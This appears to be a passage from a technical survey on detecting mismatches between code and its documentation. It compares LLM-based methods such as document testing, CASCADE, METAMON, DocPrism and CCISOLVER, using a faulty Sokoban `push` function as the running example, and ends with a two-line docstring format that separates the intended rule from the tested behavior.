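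Document testing did better. GPT-3.5 received the comment and the method's name and arguments, but not its body, because the code might have influenced the tests. It listed properties of the form "when this condition holds, the method does that" and wrote three tests for each. The score for a comment with nₚ passing and n_f failing tests is

score = nₚ − w·n_f,

where w is the weight of a failure. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If a test passes with probability p₁ when the comment is accurate and p₂ when it is not, each pass multiplies the odds of accuracy by p₁/p₂ and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). Taking logarithms turns the products into a weighted sum. The score worked best with w above 10, so that one failure outweighed ten passes. That makes sense, since a single false statement makes a comment inaccurate however many true ones surround it.

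Given one accurate and one inaccurate comment, the score ranked the accurate one higher about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At one cut-off, it removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. These figures exclude comments with a wrong intention or a nonexistent reference.

Some false alarms came from the test setup, such as when a test tried to read a missing file. Others came from properties that GPT-3.5 had invented. For example, when a comment said that a method might disappear in a future version, GPT-3.5 wrote a test that expected the method to do nothing.

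### A box against the wall

The docstring of `push` is "A box in the way moves ahead unless a wall blocks it." It translates into a short test:

```python
# a box does not move if a wall blocks it
new_agent, new_box = push(agent=2, box=3, wall=4, d=1)
assert new_box == 3
```

The function returns 4 for the box, so the assertion fails. The test checks only the box because the docstring doesn't specify where the agent ends up. A test that also required the agent to stay at 2 would be correct for Sokoban, but it would rely on the rules of the game rather than the docstring.

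Forty recorded episodes of random play could easily miss this push. But the docstring mentions a wall that blocks a box, so the tester can set up this case directly by putting a box next to a wall and calling the function once.

A program can also search for such positions. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that proposes general properties of Python code and uses the Hypothesis library to look for inputs that violate them. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) derives the properties from code specifications and includes a prompt that recommends 1,000 inputs per property. For `push`, the docstring suggests the property that a box never ends up in a wall. If the agent, box and wall start in different random cells from 0 to 9, and the direction is random, 16 of the 1,440 possible arrangements break the property. A test of 1,000 random arrangements would miss all 16 about once in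 70,000 runs.

Some properties miss the fault, though. The agent's prompt also suggests relations between outputs, which a program can check without knowing the right answer. For `push`, one such relation is that mirroring the corridor should mirror the result. The faulty function passes that check because it lets boxes into walls equally in both directions.

Document testing can't find a rule that is missing from both the words and the code. When Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the rules of the chess-like game, the model had no reason to write a comment about it, so document testing would produce no test for it. The method also misses mistakes that the words and code share, because the tests still pass. Finding these faults requires the rules of the game or recordings that show them, such as the planner's own games.

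### Newer detectors

A test may fail because the test itself is wrong, so *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) adds a second step to document testing. When a test fails, a language model writes a new version of the function from the documentation alone. The system reports a mismatch only if the new version passes a test that the original failed and fails none that the original passed. For `push`, a model that saw only the docstring and the arguments would probably write the missing wall check, and the system would report the function.

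Kiecker and colleagues tested this on 71 Java methods whose developers had later corrected the documentation, along with 814 methods that appeared consistent. They also ran versions of the system on current open-source projects and reported 13 mismatches to the developers. One was in a Java method that checks whether a text starts with any of several others. According to its documentation, the method ignores capitalization, but it doesn't. The comparison happens several function calls deeper, so reading the method alone doesn't reveal the mistake. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini directly whether this documentation was inconsistent with the code, it usually answered no. The Wordle function that always returns `True` is similar, since code that calls it looks correct.

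*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) starts from the behavior instead. A test generator runs the code and records what it returns, and GPT-3.5 judges whether each result fits the documentation. It answers five times about the result and five times about its opposite, for example that the function does *not* return "ine". Without the reversed questions, a low score identified mismatches no better than chance. In one case, GPT-3.5 accepted a wrong comparison of two fractions because it reasoned that one half is less than one third.

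This approach depends on the generator recording the right case. Generators of this kind try to run every branch of the code, and three ordinary moves cover every branch of `push`: a step into a free cell, a step into the wall and a push into a free cell. Because `push` lacks a check for a wall behind the box, it has no branch that would direct the generator to that case.

*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare code with its documentation without running the code. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 reported problems in more than 90% of functions and GPT-4.1 in 82% to 91%, often because the documentation left out some detail of the code. DocPrism has the model sort its findings into documented behavior the code doesn't implement, direct contradictions and undocumented details, then discards the undocumented details. This reduced the share of functions reported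 to 17% of 1,991 from popular projects. The researchers confirmed a real mismatch in 211 functions, or 11% of the total, which is a minimum because they checked only the reported ones. About a third of the false findings arose because the model wasn't given the code of a function being called, which is common in a long simulator.

*CCISOLVER* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compares the old and new versions of a method and predicts whether the change has made its comment wrong. If so, a second model rewrites the comment. People judged 65% of these rewrites successful. CCISOLVER can't check a first draft, which has no earlier version, but every round of a repair loop produces an old and a new version. It could in principle catch a docstring that became outdated after a repair like the one that turned `plus_collected` into a counter. It covers only comments on whole Java methods, so it would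 need changes to handle Python or comments inside a function.

In the table, precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of real mismatches that the method reports.

| Method | Share of mismatches in the test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiecker and colleagues, tests only | 50% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kiecker and colleagues, with second version | 50% | 0.88 | 0.21 |
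| Kiecker and colleagues, with second version | 10% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Lee and colleagues, usual threshold | 50% | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Lee and colleagues, stricter threshold | 50% | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Xu and colleagues | at least 11% | 0.63 | not measured |
| Zhong and colleagues | 50% | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because precision depends on the share of comments that are mismatched. Any report about an accurate comment is a false alarm, so precision falls as the share of accurate comments rises. If one comment in ten were outdated, about half of the reports would be false at the error rates of Zhong and colleagues.

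Results also depend on the kind of test data. Lee and colleagues created their mismatches by inserting faults into working code. Zhong and colleagues used a cleaned version of an older collection, which had labeled a comment as outdated if a programmer changed it along with the code. They checked 600 of those labels by hand and found that 274 were wrong, often because the programmer had only added or removed detail. Xu and colleagues found that an earlier detector had a precision of 0.83 on that collection but only 0.08 on code and comments as they occur in real projects.

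Running these detectors takes fairly little computation, but checking their reports is slow. Zhong and colleagues' system takes about 0.6 seconds per case. DocPrism takes about 22 seconds per function, but a person needs 5 to 15 minutes to check each of its reports. Kiecker and colleagues' system writes about eight tests per function, and they suggest running it overnight. Lee and colleagues' method needs ten model answers for every recorded result.

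None of these studies used a model newer than the GPT-4.1 family, so current models would probably make fewer reasoning mistakes. But a vague docstring would still be ambiguous. In the two false alarms that Kiecker and colleagues examined, the tests and the new version of the function were based on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation didn't specify.

A person must also decide whether the documentation or the code is wrong. In the text-matching method, the documentation was wrong. In a random integer generator, the documentation was right and the code crashed when the minimum was very large. A third function, in a finance library, sets a value and returns the difference from the old one. Its documentation was true but didn't say that it returns the difference, and most programmers would expect the new value.

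### Checks for environment code

The arguments and constants in environment code represent parts of a world, which allows checks that would make little sense for most software. One check is to vary each argument and see whether the output changes. The tests of physics programs described earlier did this for the action, by reversing it or setting it to zero. The same check works for any other argument, but it has to cover different situations.

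When the agent in `push` starts at 2 and steps right with the box at 6, out of the way, moving the wall from 9 to 3 changes the agent's new position from 3 to 2. The output therefore depends on `wall`, and a check that stopped here would find nothing wrong. But with the box at 3, the function returns 3 and 4 both when the wall is at 9 and when it is at 4. When a box is in the way, the wall's position makes no difference unless it is the box's own cell, where a wall can't be. According to the docstring, this is exactly when a wall should matter.

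The check needs only a few function calls and no language model. But someone who knows the game must say which arguments should matter and when. Otherwise, the check will raise false alarms about arguments that a shared interface requires but a particular game doesn't use. The check can also miss arguments that affect the output in the wrong way, so the Reacher programs that treated the fingertip as a free point could pass. To catch them, an auditor would have to apply the same action in several positions and compare the movements.

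Constants with physical names can be compared with measurements. The two link lengths in the successful Reacher program should add up to the arm's greatest reach, which can be measured from a recording where the arm is straight. A negative friction can be rejected without measuring anything. It also helps to change a constant, such as the grasp radius of 0.40 m, and predict the recordings again. If the predictions are about as good with 0.05 m, the recordings don't determine the radius, and the fitted value isn't evidence that the constant does what its name implies. Bai and Xiong similarly found that a tested solver helps only when the recordings contain the events it models.

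The true values here come from a ruler, a data sheet or the recordings. Comparing a program's numbers with them can raise false alarms when the data determine only a ratio. If a program uses an object's mass only to divide a force, doubling both the mass and the force leaves every prediction the same, so a mass twice the measured value is not necessarily a mistake.

The third check combines a renaming test with a description. A language model reads only the version with neutral names and no comments or docstring, and describes what the code does. A person or a second model then compares that description with the docstring. A good description of the neutral version of `push` would be "`a` moves by `d` unless it would land on `c`. If it lands on `b`, then `b` also moves by `d`, whatever the value of `c`." Since `b` is the box and `c` is the wall, "whatever the value of `c`" contradicts the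 docstring.

This check needs two model calls per function and a list that matches old names with new ones. The model can still misread the code, and the comments that Kang and colleagues collected show how often older models did, so the description should also go through document testing. No one seems to have measured how well the check works on environment code. It will probably work best on short functions, since a description of a long one can leave out the condition that matters.

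### Comments rewritten from the code

The easiest way to fix a comment that doesn't match the code is to have a language model write a new one from the code. The new comment will usually be closer to the actual behavior. For `push`, it might read "A box in the way always moves ahead, even into a wall", which would not mislead anyone about the function. But the rule that the function breaks would no longer be written anywhere in the program.

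*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a single line, `return sorted(list)`. In Python, this puts capital letters before small ones. The line is correct only if the programmer wanted that order rather than one that ignores case, and the code doesn't show which one was intended.

They also measured how much comments help a model fix bugs. They trained two small models on Java methods with known bugs and fixes. GPT-3.5 wrote comments on each method's purpose, workings, use and properties, based on the *corrected* code. The table shows how often a model reproduced the programmer's fix exactly.

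| Model, trained with comments | No comments at repair | Comments from the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 5.09% | 12.77% |

These comments partly give away the answer, since GPT-3.5 had seen the correction. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't work in practice, because nobody has the corrected code yet. When GPT-3.5 instead wrote the comments from the faulty code, they didn't help. CodeT5+ fell from 2.78% to 2.67%, and a version trained without comments fell from 3.26% to 2.92%. These small drops are weak evidence of harm, but they show that the large gain came from information about what the code should do.

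In a repair loop, rewriting every comment to match the current code would remove the record of the intended rule just when the model needs it. But if the old comments stay, a reader may mistake the intended rule for what the code does. Xu and colleagues decided against automatic rewriting for a related reason. In one project, a function is documented as returning the highest position in a list plus one, but it returns the highest position. Without knowing the project, they couldn't tell whether the code or the documentation was wrong.

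An auditor has to answer two questions about a code world model: what it will do when a planner runs it, and whether the real environment does the same. An accurate description of behavior helps with the first, and a statement of the intended rule is necessary for the second. A single sentence can't serve both purposes when the code is faulty. The docstring of `push` could keep them apart like this:

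```python
"""Rule (from the game's instructions): a box cannot enter a wall.
Behavior (from test runs): a pushed box moves even into a wall.
"""
```

The first line must come from a source outside the program, such as the written rules or a person who knows the game. A language model can write the second, as long as software tests it against the code. Here the two lines contradict each other, so a reader can see the fault without tracing the code. After a repair, software can rerun the tests and update the second line, but the first should change only if someone finds that the rule was wrong.
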